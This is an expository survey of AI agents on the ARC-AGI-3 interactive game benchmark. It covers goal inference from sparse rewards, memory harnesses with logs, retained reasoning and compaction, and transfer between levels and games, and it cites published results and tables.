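An agent whose world model correctly predicts every movement in a game may still not know how to win. The game ls20 helps separate four things that people often confuse when they talk about goals. The player carries a small pattern onto special tiles that change the pattern's shape, rotation or colour, then takes it to a target chamber.

- The reward signal is what the environment returns. In ARC-AGI-3 this is a status (not finished, win or game over) and a count of completed levels, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* lists.
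- The win condition is the test in the game's code that produces the signal. A level of ls20 ends when the pattern has matched every target chamber.
- The adopted goal is what the agent is trying to bring about, which may be something else entirely. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout.
- A subgoal is a state the agent wants because it leads towards the adopted goal, such as standing on the tile that rotates the pattern.

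A reward doesn't prove that the adopted goal was right, since Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 with a mistaken theory. An agent can also reach its adopted goal and get no reward, as *Tycho* with Opus 4.8 did in sk48, a game about a gripper and coloured blocks. The agent had an accurate program but didn't know the goal, so it tried several readings of a picture in the game's status display, including a horizontal train of colours, a vertical dock, and arrangements that also fixed the gripper's position. The program produced a long plan that reached each of these goals, but the real level never ended. A version of Tycho that automatically repaired its model completed all eight levels of the same game, but each version was run only once, so this may have been luck.

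### Why one win leaves many goals possible

Knowing a game's transition rule $T$ perfectly doesn't determine its set of winning states $G$. Suppose a level has 20 possible states and the agent has visited eight of them without winning. Any non-empty set of the other 12 could be the winning set, which leaves $2^{12} - 1 = 4{,}095$ possibilities. If the agent then wins in one of the 12, each of the other 11 may still be in $G$ or not, so $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ possibilities remain. By this count, the win eliminates about half of the possibilities, as would visiting a new state that turned out not to be a winning one.

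To infer the goal from sparse feedback, an agent has to prefer simple conditions, such as "every block is in an outline", to arbitrary lists of states. It also needs a general condition because the next level has different states. Several simple conditions may still fit the feedback. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), which studies a compressed Qwen model on the public games, warns that success can leave competing explanations unresolved.

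### A worked example with three candidate goals

Suppose the first level of an invented game has one blue block and one blue outline, which lies at the right-hand edge of the board. The player pushes the block to the right, and the level ends when the block enters the outline. Three win conditions fit:

- "Match": every block is in an outline of its own colour.
- "Any": at least one block is in an outline.
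- "Edge": a block touches the right-hand edge.

The player starts out thinking that these are 50%, 30% and 20% likely. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each condition $G_i$ after some evidence $e$:

$$P(G_i \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid G_i)\,P(G_i)}{\sum_j P(e \mid G_j)\,P(G_j)}$$

In a deterministic game, $P(e \mid G_i)$ is 1 if the condition predicts what happened and 0 if it doesn't. All three conditions predict that the first level ends at exactly this move, so the win doesn't change their probabilities.

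The second level has a blue block and a red block, and their outlines are in the middle of the board.

| What the player has seen | Match | Any | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Level one ends | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Blue block enters the blue outline, level two continues | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Red block enters the red outline, level two ends | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The order of the tests affects how many actions the agent needs. Suppose filling the blue outline takes 6 actions and filling both takes 14 in total. If the level still hasn't ended, pushing the red block to the edge takes another 5. An agent that follows this plan wins in an average of $0.5 \times 14 + 0.3 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 19 = 12.6$ actions.

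Pushing the blue block straight to the edge would be the quickest test, taking only 4 actions. But the player can't pull the block back, so if the level continues, the player has to use another action to restart. Starting with this test takes $0.2 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 11 + 0.5 \times 19 = 13.6$ actions on average.

*Explore Before You Solve* also describes an agent's uncertainty about the goal as a probability for each possible win condition, given everything the agent has seen so far. It argues that an agent that immediately commits to the most likely goal wastes actions in proportion to the entropy of these probabilities. The example suggests that the waste also depends on which goal the agent commits to. An agent that commits to "match" loses nothing if "any" is true, because it fills one outline on the way to filling both. But if "match" is true, an agent that commits to "any" might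 push the blue block into the red outline and have to restart.

The same ambiguity occurs in ls20. On a level with one target chamber, "match a chamber" and "match every chamber" are the same condition. The two conditions differ on the sixth level, which has two chambers.

### Evidence about the goal

Level completion is the most direct evidence of the goal, but an agent may have trouble seeing what the winning state looked like. After a winning action, the environment returns a stack of frames that ends with the winning board followed by the first board of the next level. The first version of Tycho stored the first frame of the stack as the winning board. This was the wrong frame for about half of the completed levels in each run with Opus 4.8. It was also wrong for 97 of 183 levels with GPT-5.6 Sol and for the same number with Opus 5. Those two models still completed every level, so they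 could evidently work out the goals from other evidence, such as the board before the last move.

Ordinary frames also provide evidence about the goal. If a board meets a candidate win condition and the level continues, the candidate is wrong or incomplete. An agent with a good log of past frames can therefore reject some goals without taking any more actions.

Visual cues can suggest a goal before any level has ended. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that in ft09, small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The painting game cd82 displays the picture to reproduce. But the picture in sk48 had several plausible interpretations, and the designers banned cultural symbols, so an agent can't count on a flag or a green exit.

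A game over shows the agent what to avoid, which narrows its choice of routes more than its choice of goals. Game overs are also rare, with only 12 to 15 fatal actions across all 25 games in each of Tycho's runs with Opus 4.8.

Level design also gives clues to the goal. The first level is a tutorial and later levels combine earlier ideas, so the win condition from one level is a sensible first guess for the next. Courtis and colleagues caution that a later level can add a new condition for reward. Tycho's prompt includes some of this design knowledge, telling the agent that people can solve every level with a manageable amount of interaction. Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge that such hints narrow the problem, although the hints don't reveal any particular game's goal.

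### Other people's goals and an agent's own aims

Inverse reinforcement learning also infers a goal, but from another agent's behaviour. The learner assumes that the agent is acting sensibly and looks for a reward function that would make its actions a good choice. For example, someone who walks past two open cafés to reach a third probably prefers the third. An ARC-AGI-3 agent has nobody to watch, so it must learn from how the environment responds to its own actions. The closest equivalent to watching someone else's choices is studying the layout of a level, since the designer usually had a reason for putting each object where it is.

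Intrinsic motivation, such as an exploration bonus, gives an agent aims without any knowledge of the designer's goal.

ARC Prize's descriptions of its benchmark mix these ideas. *ARC-AGI-3* includes in goal-setting the choice of desirable states from the agent's "own intrinsic drive and environmental cues", and it also requires the agent to infer the win condition. In its earlier report on the 2025 preview, ARC Prize instead asked whether players can set subgoals while the ultimate goal is unknown.

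### Win conditions as code

Several agents from 2026 write the suspected win condition as a predicate, a function that returns true or false for a given state. In OPINE-World, Courtis and colleagues compute the predicted reward for moving from state $\hat{s}$ to $\hat{s}'$ through action $a$ as

$$\hat{R}(\hat{s}, a, \hat{s}') = r^0 + (r^+ - r^0)\,\hat{G}(\hat{s}, a, \hat{s}')$$

where $r^0$ is the reward for an ordinary step, $r^+$ is the reward for completing a level, and $\hat{G}$ is 1 if the suspected condition holds and 0 otherwise. In ft09, $r^0$ is 0 and $r^+$ is 1.

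The agent first describes the condition in ordinary language. Its notes for ft09 record that each answer cell has a required colour, that the game has no submit button, and that the reward comes when all the cells are right at once. The main part of its code, slightly shortened, is:

```python
def satisfied(cell, state):
    return color(cell, state) == required_color(cell, state)

def reward_function(state, action, _):
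    after = apply_click(state, action)
    return float(all(satisfied(c, after)
                     for c in answer_cells(after)))
```

At the start of a new level, the system turns the written goal into requirements for the objects on that level. The program must reproduce every transition and reward in the log. A predicate fails if it is true for a past state in which the level continued, or false for the move that ended a level. Before the first win, a predicate that is always false passes this check, so the agent has to act on a guess to learn anything about the goal.

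An optimistic plan, which assumes the guessed goal is right, also helps locate errors. If a frame differs from the prediction, the program has a wrong movement rule or omits some hidden state. If every frame matches but the level doesn't end where the program predicts a win, the guessed goal is wrong.

A program normally contains only one version of the goal at a time, so Tycho's instructions tell the model builder to keep competing win conditions, and an action that would distinguish between them, while the goal is uncertain. Courtis and colleagues likewise keep candidate goals in written notes.

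Tycho's records also show that an agent doesn't always put its goal into the program. With Opus 4.8 and a builder that worked on request, the programs available before each move recognised only 20% of the winning moves on which Lehmann and colleagues could test them, compared with 78% with automatic repair. Yet the on-request version completed slightly more levels, so the acting agent must often have kept the goal in its notes or reasoning, or won without fully understanding why.

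### Invented signs of progress

When real feedback comes only at the end of a level, an agent may treat something that changes sooner as a sign of progress. In cn04, Opus 4.7 had correctly found by step 23 that it could rotate a shape and then place it. According to ARC Prize, it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was pursuing supposed progress in the top row of the screen.

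A false signal of this kind can be hard to give up because it may seem to confirm whatever the agent does. The bar in tu93, for example, shrinks with every move, whether or not the move is useful. An agent can test such a bar by making a move that should not help. If the bar shrinks by the same amount, it probably counts moves. Tycho's instructions to the builder include a warning that a draining counter is a cost and not a success.

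The software around an agent can also record a success that did not happen. Lehmann and colleagues found that the released evaluator for *Explore Before You Solve* handles a win, a game over and an empty response the same way, and that the agent records all three as solved. The reported scores may therefore count losses as wins.

*Guessing Without Momentum* points out that a change to the harness can make a model check more without helping it complete more levels, because checks use computation, extra descriptions fill the context window, and exploratory actions lower the score.

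### Experiments that reveal the rules or the goal

One way to measure how hard a goal is to infer is to tell the agent the goal and see how much its performance improves. *Witness* (2026), a study of agents in interactive puzzle games, runs a similar test by adding a human-written card to the prompt at test time that states the game's win condition and mechanics. It also tests a card of unrelated text to check whether the longer prompt alone explains any change.

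The rule cards helped the base model little, which suggests that it had trouble acting on the rules even when it was given them. The cards significantly improved the versions trained with reinforcement learning, so part of their difficulty had been discovering the rules. Sometimes, however, a trained model reasoned about the card for so long that it ran out of context before writing a plan.

Claude Opus was much more efficient when it had the cards, in most cases scoring far above 100 on an uncapped version of RHAE. The advantage was clearest on early levels, where the human player had taken many steps to discover the rules. This isn't a fair comparison of skill, because the human count includes those steps and Opus had the answers in advance.

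*Gym-V* (2026) compared training with and without the game's rules in the prompt. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the model largely failed to improve without the rules but improved steadily with them. The rules also led to higher rewards in FrozenLake and 2048. In Minesweeper, the model did better without the rules, possibly because the numbers it uncovers give feedback after each move, while the rules may distract it or make it too cautious. But these models received rewards over many plays of a game during reinforcement learning, so they had far more evidence about the goal than an agent that plays a game once.

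*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) gives agents the goal from the start. They must discover the hidden rules of 20 kinds of text game, some of which are designed to contradict common knowledge about games. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents can learn rules, but not whether they can infer the goal.

None of these experiments isolates goal inference, because *Witness* reveals the goal and the mechanics together, *Gym-V* varies the rules as a whole, and *Learn2Play Bench* never withholds the goal. To isolate it, researchers could give the same agent the mechanics of a set of games and compare its performance with and without the win conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, the strongest models might gain little from being told the win conditions, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter without being told any of the goals.

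## Memory across a long interaction

An agent that has worked out a game's rules and goal must remember them until the game ends, often for hundreds of actions. It may also need to remember its own moves. In g50t, for example, the player can rewind, which creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. Later levels require several ghosts to hold switches open. An agent that has forgotten its moves can't predict where the ghosts will go, even if it knows every rule of the game.

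### What an agent needs to remember

- Observations preserve what the screen no longer shows, such as a part of the map that has scrolled away.
- Actions link each change on the screen to its cause.
- Reasoning explains why the agent acted, for example that it walked to a switch in order to leave a ghost there.
- Confirmed rules let it plan without repeating old tests.
- Rejected rules keep it from returning to ideas that the evidence has ruled out.

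An agent that forgets what it has learned needs extra actions to relearn it. Suppose an agent began with eight equally likely rules and has rejected six, reducing its uncertainty from 3 bits to 1. If it forgets which rules it rejected, it needs at least two more tests on average to regain those 2 bits, because a test with two possible outcomes yields at most 1 bit.

A complete log of observations and actions contains the evidence for and against each rule, so an agent with the log can infer the rules again from it. The agent can't always recover a plan this way, because the same actions may fit several intentions.

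### Four kinds of memory

| Where the information is | What it can hold | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | General knowledge from training, such as how falling objects behave | Everything about the current game, unless the system trains during play |
| Context window | Recent frames, moves and replies, word for word | Whatever exceeds the length limit |
| Hidden reasoning state | Interpretations and plans that the model didn't include in its reply | Everything, if the harness doesn't pass it on |
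| External files | Full logs, notes and programs | Nothing that the agent or harness saved, but the agent has to look it up |

A harness can carry the model's private reasoning, called the hidden reasoning state, from one move to the next without being able to read it. When a harness calls the model through OpenAI's Responses API, it sends the ID of the previous response, and the service restores the reasoning behind that response. This reasoning takes up space in the context window, so a long game eventually requires compaction.

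*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the context in a model's window from the much larger record the model can reach with tools. It also describes a trade-off in deciding what to save, since a short record is easier to search but may omit a detail that matters later. For instance, an agent might press an unfamiliar key on open floor and note only that "the key does nothing". If the key works next to red blocks, the note leaves out where the agent pressed it, which would explain the failure.

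### How quickly frames fill the context window

OpenAI reports that its models read a text grid at one token per character, so a frame of 4,096 cells takes at least 4,096 tokens. *VISTA*, from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), instead sends frames as pictures, which take far fewer tokens. The last column below assumes 685 actions, the average human baseline for a public game, with one frame per action.

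| Format of each frame | Tokens per frame | Frames in a 200,000-token window | Tokens for 685 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text grid | 4,096 | 48 | 2.8 million |
| Picture, 512 pixels wide | about 308 | 649 | 211,000 |
| Picture, 256 pixels wide | about 77 | 2,597 | 53,000 |

Animations fill the context window faster. The official protocol passes on up to seven frames per action, or 28,672 tokens as text, so about seven such actions would fill a 200,000-token window.

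A larger window postpones the problem but raises the cost, because the model processes its history again at each move. If a harness sends every earlier text frame each time, the total after $n$ moves is

$$4{,}096 \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

For 685 moves, that is about 960 million tokens. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, but the expense is still large. When *VISTA* raised its agent's context limit from 200,000 to 780,000 tokens, the agent used 105.7 million tokens per game instead of 30.7 million and scored no higher.

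### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

OpenAI began its July 2026 experiment because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official test, even though it could finish commercial games such as Pokémon FireRed. In the records of its attempts, the model thought for a long time before each action and made little progress.

OpenAI traced much of the trouble to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest messages from long histories. The model still had access to its recent moves and the brief notes accompanying them, but it had to interpret the game again at each step. So OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages.

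The length limit changed from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, which made little difference because grids made up most of the text. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the number of output tokens fell to about a sixth. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had completed more than the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six. For comparison, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

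OpenAI published only the combined score, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Measuring that would also require running the model with each change on its own. OpenAI reports that when the model's reasoning was retained, it spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies, and that compaction helped it keep what it had learned over longer runs.

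The result is also hard to interpret because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained. The official harness therefore both removed information and put the model in a situation it hadn't been trained for. A model trained without retained reasoning might have written fuller notes and lost less.

### The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter

ARC Prize's two test conditions differ in what the model receives at its next move. With the Standard harness, the model keeps its earlier thinking only if it wrote that thinking in its reply. The official prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," so a model can use its reply to save a rule, a rejected idea or a plan. The prompt includes no warning that the model's private reasoning will be lost.

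Because the Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long histories, the model can continue a plan it never wrote in a reply. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize doesn't give models code execution or other extra tools by default, so the adapter's advantage comes from managing context.

For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published scores and costs on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers:

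| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 percentage points with the Standard harness but made little difference with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the differences of about a point within the adapter column may be due to chance.

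A likely explanation is that extra thinking partly replaces reasoning the model has lost. A model that has to reconstruct its understanding at every move benefits from more time to do so, and may also write better notes, while one that still has its earlier reasoning doesn't need to repeat the work. The token counts fit this explanation. In 167 cases where Astra solved the same game at the same effort with both harnesses, TNW reports that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

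More effort also lowered the total cost in both conditions. ARC Prize attributes this to Astra finishing games in fewer actions, which meant the harness made fewer calls to the model.

### Searching a complete log

Compaction preserves more than deletion does but still loses information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that when a coding agent's history is compacted, the summary can leave out why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI therefore gave Astra an experimental alternative in Codex, its coding agent. The model keeps notes across context windows and can search the earlier windows for anything the notes omit.

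Fox and colleagues, at Duke University, apply the same idea to games in a harness called PRO-LONG. They start with an ordinary coding agent that can run programs and write files. After each action, the harness adds an entry to a log, and it never deletes or summarises anything:

- the action number, level, attempt and score
- the agent's summary of its plan
- the action it chose
- the full board that resulted

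The agent searches this log with text commands or Python. For example, it can find every change in the score to see which moves completed levels. In the game s5i5, Claude Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed the logged actions through its own simulator and compared the predicted boards with the real ones. The model then used the differences to correct a rule.

Fox and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 on the public games with a limit of 500 actions per game. As coding agents, the models scored an average of 18 percentage points higher with the log than without it. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. The agents did worse with a log of only the last 25 actions than with the full log.

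They then varied the tools available to GPT-5.5 with the full log:

| Tools | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

When GPT-5.5 could use only a file-reading tool, it had access to its whole history but scored about the same as the agent with the full set of tools and no log. A record seems to be of limited use to an agent that can't search it efficiently. But Python also helps an agent analyse the current board and plan its moves, so better recall doesn't account for all of the 11 points that Python added.

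Two further tests support the view that the log itself was responsible for the higher scores. When Fox and colleagues deleted the agent's other files before every call to the model, the version with the log scored 40.7%, almost the same as before, while the version without it fell from 24.0% to 19.9%. They also let GPT-5.5 hold only 64,000 tokens of context before compaction, instead of 244,000. The version with the log did no worse, scoring 44.3%, but the other version declined.

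The log helped only slightly in sb26 and cd82, where the current board shows most of what the player needs to know. But in m0r0, a maze in which the player moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. The agent had used its log to write a simulator, then searched the simulator for routes of more than 50 actions.

Agents can also use a log to carry lessons from one attempt to the next. Fox and colleagues had agents make five attempts at the same dungeon in NetHack, a game that ends when the player's character dies. The log made only a modest difference in the first attempt, before there was much to remember. After five attempts, GPT-5.6's best progress score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

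### Retrieving past frames in VISTA

*VISTA* stores the history as pictures. The harness keeps every frame, including those in animations, and labels it with its turn and frame number. The model sees the current board and has three main tools:

- `inspect` retrieves any past frames and can enlarge part of them.
- `read_pixels` gives the exact colours in a chosen area.
- `play` carries out an action.

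The model also keeps two files, one for lasting knowledge about the game and one for its current work. When the context is nearly full, it writes a short handover summary and continues in a new context with the same files, pictures and action history. In one game, the board reset and hid what the model had explored. The model used a single request to retrieve four frames from the previous 22 turns, then rebuilt the map from them.

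The researchers added the parts of the system to GPT-5.6 Sol's setup one at a time and measured the score on the public games. Each row includes the changes above it.

| Change | RHAE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness with text grids | 13.33% | |
| Pictures instead of text grids | 47.32% | 34.0 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66% | 4.3 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82% | 14.2 |
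| Note files and advice to build a model of the game | 70.05% | 4.2 |
| Retrieval and enlargement of past frames | 94.10% | 24.1 |
| Exact pixel values | 99.00% | 4.9 |

The largest gain came from replacing text with pictures. This may have partly improved memory as well as perception, because a picture takes about a thirteenth as many tokens as a text grid and so leaves more room for history. The finished system scored about the same when switched back to text grids and needed only slightly more actions, though it used more than twice as many tokens. Text was therefore not a major obstacle once the model could look up any past frame.

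The tool that retrieves frames also lets the model enlarge small details, so its 24-point gain doesn't come from memory alone. In BabyVision, a test with still pictures and no history to remember, *VISTA* raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on tracing mazes and lines from 41.0% to 63.2%. The gains also depend on the order of the additions, and the note files might have added more than four points if the model hadn't already had a continuous conversation.

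Claude Opus 5 scored 100% with VISTA, up from 40.68% with the official harness, and used 57.4% fewer actions than the human baseline. All these results come from public games released before the models, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have seen the games in training.

### Whether memory was the missing ability

For GPT-6 Astra, most of the gap came from the test's restriction on memory. With the same weights and the same hidden games, its score at medium effort rose from 38.6% to 98.4% when the harness preserved its reasoning and compacted its history. The model must already have been able to explore, infer rules and find goals, since the harness supplied none of these abilities.

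Astra's lower score on the Standard harness partly reflects how well it writes notes for a reader who can't see its thoughts. The harness lets a model write down everything it needs, so a model that recorded its rules, rejected ideas and plans in each reply would lose much less. This skill matters whenever one agent hands work to another, though the prompt gives the model little reason to expect that it will have to read its own replies without its earlier thoughts. ARC Prize's policy says that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions", and which question an ARC-AGI-3 score should answer is a separate dispute.

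Memory explains less about earlier models' scores. Under the same restriction in the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and Astra scored 62.7%, so Astra must have been better at learning the games, taking notes or both. Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games even after OpenAI retained its reasoning and compacted its history.

GPT-5.5 had a complete, searchable history in the Duke harness but scored only 41.2%. In OPINE-World, which also made it write the rules as a program and choose tests systematically, it scored 84.3%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because OPINE-World allowed 2,000 actions per game and the Duke harness allowed 500. GPT-5.5's scores in the Duke harness also varied widely between runs. Taking the best result for each game from five runs would have raised its score to 60.1%, so the model could often solve a game using its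 history but didn't do so reliably.

When an agent with a good memory fails, it is mostly because it misinterprets what it remembers. Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 with a false theory about clicking, and a perfect record of that win would have preserved the theory along with the evidence. Liu and colleagues examined records of successful language-model runs on the public games from VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World. They found 593 false conclusions about game mechanisms, and evidence that the agent later corrected 451. In the other 142 cases, the agent won without any sign that it had noticed its mistake.

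The game bp35, in which the direction of gravity can change, remained difficult even with a full log. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored zero on it both with and without an early Duke harness. When Fox and colleagues later gave Fable 5 the complete log and up to 2,000 actions per game, it scored 94.6% across the public set, but bp35 accounted for $298 of the run's $1,500 cost.

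## Transfer between levels and between games

An agent may remember everything that happened on one level and still not know how much of it applies to the next. Three kinds of transfer matter for ARC-AGI-3:

- Rule transfer carries a mechanism from one level of a game to the next, such as "clicking a green support removes it".
- Learning-skill transfer carries a way of investigating from one game to another, such as trying every key once before making a plan.
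- Harness transfer occurs when software that someone designed around a few games also works on games the designer never saw.

The levels of one game share most of their rules, but different games share very few, because ARC Prize's designers deliberately kept the overlap small. The rule about green supports in bp35, for example, is useless in ls20. An agent that carries over only rules, and not skill at learning, can therefore improve throughout a game without being better prepared for the next one.

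### False rules that survive a win

In 22 of the 25 public games, later levels add new kinds of object, and in several they change a rule's parameters, as Lenton, Arif and Mahmood report in *Continual-ARC* (2026). The agent therefore has to work out which old rules still hold and what is new.

An agent can carry a false rule through this process without noticing if it takes a win as proof of the rule. In ka59, Opus 4.7 won the first level with a wrong theory about clicking, carried it into the second, and never recovered. Such a mistake lowers the score heavily because later levels count for more. ka59 has seven levels, and the first is worth at most 1/28 (3.6%) of the game score, of which Opus earned 2.04%.

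A correct rule doesn't guarantee success on the next level. In ar25, Opus 4.7 identified the mirrored movement by step 4 and won the first level. On the second, it found at step 227 that the axis of the mirror could move, but then pursued imaginary rules about punching holes and flipping shapes. It scored 0.15%. ARC Prize concludes that models need an explicit check on why they won a level. A model could, for example, identify which other rules could have produced the same win, then choose an early action on the next level that distinguishes between them.

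### Training a system to learn

Training can give a system a skill at learning that transfers to new tasks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its weights until it plays a particular game well. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a system on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one without changing its weights.

RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, does this with a recurrent network, which passes a list of numbers called its hidden state from each step to the next:

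1. Draw a task at random from a large collection without telling the network which task it is.
2. Let the network play the task for several episodes. At each step it receives the observation, its last action, the reward and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended.
3. Keep the hidden state between episodes of the same task, and clear it when the task changes.
4. Adjust the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes.

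For a task $M$ with $K$ episodes, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t r_{k,t}\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $r_{k,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of episode $k$.

Suppose each task has two buttons and lasts five episodes, with one press per episode. One button always gives 1 point and the other always gives none. An agent that always presses the left button scores 2.5 points on average. An agent that switches after a failure scores 5 points half the time and 4 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. Because no fixed choice of button works across tasks, training favours weights that make the network try a button, store the result in its hidden state and use it to choose the next press.

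In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind extended this approach with AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world called XLand. The tasks varied in layout, goals and the rules for what happens when objects touch. AdA used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to remember earlier attempts. An automatic curriculum selected tasks at the limit of AdA's current ability. On new tasks in the same world, AdA adapted about as quickly as people did.

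Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, teaches a transformer to imitate the process of learning. The transformer trains on the full learning histories of ordinary reinforcement learning agents, from first attempts to skilled play. It learns to predict each next action from a stretch of history that spans several episodes, because a single episode doesn't show how an agent improves. On a new task, the transformer keeps improving without changes to its weights.

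These methods still depend on people to choose the tasks. An agent trained only on tasks about buttons would have no reason to learn how to investigate gravity. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* also points out that meta-learning systems such as RL² and AdA adapt within a network design and training procedure that people supplied.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applied meta-reinforcement learning to language models. It then tested a meta-trained model and an ordinarily trained one on Sokoban with more boxes and Minesweeper with more mines. Both models performed worse as the games got harder, but on the hardest settings the meta-trained model led by 10% in Sokoban and 5% in Minesweeper. These were harder versions of the training games, so the results don't show how well either model would learn a new game.

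### Language models trained on games

Several groups have trained language models on games in the hope of improving their performance on other tasks, but few have tested the models on games they hadn't trained on. *Play to Generalize* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Snake and Rotation and reported that it generalised strongly to Atari games it hadn't trained on. *SPIRAL* (2025) had a model play two-player text games against itself, which improved its results on unfamiliar games and academic reasoning tests by up to 10%.

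More recent studies measure transfer mainly on reasoning problems. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks with scores from −1 to 1. On new instances of the same tasks, its average score rose from 0.012 to 0.319. They then compared this training with the same procedure on mathematics and code, using 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a separate collection of puzzles:

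| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Code | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

Games gave the largest improvement, but only 1.2 points more than mathematics. Tests on competition mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive.

Training on a wider range of games seems to help a little. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 new two-player games, bringing its collection to 29 families. The small model Qwen3-4B-Base first imitated a larger model playing these games, then played against itself. Its average on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after imitation and 64.9 after self-play. But imitating the same larger model on only the three original games raised the average to 60.6, and imitating it on reasoning problems without games raised it to 60.8. Most of the improvement therefore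 came from learning from a stronger model, and the extra games added about two points during imitation.

*Stratagem* (2026) argues that self-play teaches tricks specific to each game when the only reward is for the final result. Its method gives more weight to games in which the model's reasoning could apply elsewhere. This improved performance in mathematics, general reasoning and code, but those gains don't show whether the model would learn a new game faster.

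These training games also provide information that ARC-AGI-3 does not. GameSmith's prompts include the rules, and GlyphBench provides a legend for the symbols on the board, so models trained this way practise playing by known rules more than discovering hidden ones. Developers could train on games with hidden rules instead, but practice games that closely resembled ARC-AGI-3 would make its scores less informative.

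### Libraries of skills

An agent can also store skills outside its weights. Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent, keeps a library of skills, each saved as a short program with a description. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes how Voyager adds a program only after GPT-4 judges that it worked, and retrieves the most relevant programs for each new task. When researchers gave the library to a different agent, that agent solved tasks it couldn't solve before. Both agents played Minecraft, so the skills transferred between agents and tasks but not between games.

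*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent, TheoryCoder-2, that reuses a library of abstract actions across several games. A language model writes the actions, each with conditions and effects. "Open door", for example, might require a key and result in an open door. One planner arranges these actions into a plan, and a second uses a program that simulates the game to turn each action into key presses. In a new game, the agent reuses the actions it already has and adds others as needed.

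In the game Labyrinth, the agent learned an action for moving to a given position and reused it in Maze and Sokoban. The table compares the agent's token use with that of a version that started every level with an empty library.

| Environment | Tokens with the library | Tokens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 19,737 | 21,236 |
| Sokoban | 7,171 | 8,441 |
| Three BabyAI levels that combine earlier skills | 6,943 | 134,917 |
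| Three later MiniHack levels | 0 | 15,969 |

TheoryCoder-2's library reduced token use by only 7% in Maze and 15% in Sokoban. Nearly all of the reduction came from BabyAI and MiniHack, where the agent had learned the relevant skills on earlier levels of the same environment. Even with the library, the agent failed one of the three BabyAI levels. TheoryCoder-2 also had an easier task than an ARC-AGI-3 agent, because its prompt stated the goal and it received a text description of the objects.

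ARC-AGI-3 agents can score well without any such library. The agents in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) scored 85.1% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent played a single game, and an audit found none that had read another game's files. Rodionov likewise gives his agent an empty workspace for every game. He suggests adding shared routines for searching, breaking goals into parts and comparing models, which would carry over general methods without revealing any game's solution.

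### Notes and programs compared with trained weights

Lenton and colleagues built a benchmark, Continual-ARC, to test whether experience helps a system with tasks it has already encountered and with new ones. Most of their experiments use the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Over 200 rounds, the system encounters each of 25 puzzle rules eight times, always with a new input. It can submit answers or request examples, and each wrong answer or example uses up part of a fixed budget. The system then stops learning and is tested on new instances of the 25 rules, followed by 100 puzzles with new rules.

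To measure what a system gained from its experience, the researchers compare it with a copy whose memory they erase before every puzzle. If the copy uses a share $U_0$ of the budget and the experienced system uses $U$, the share saved is

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

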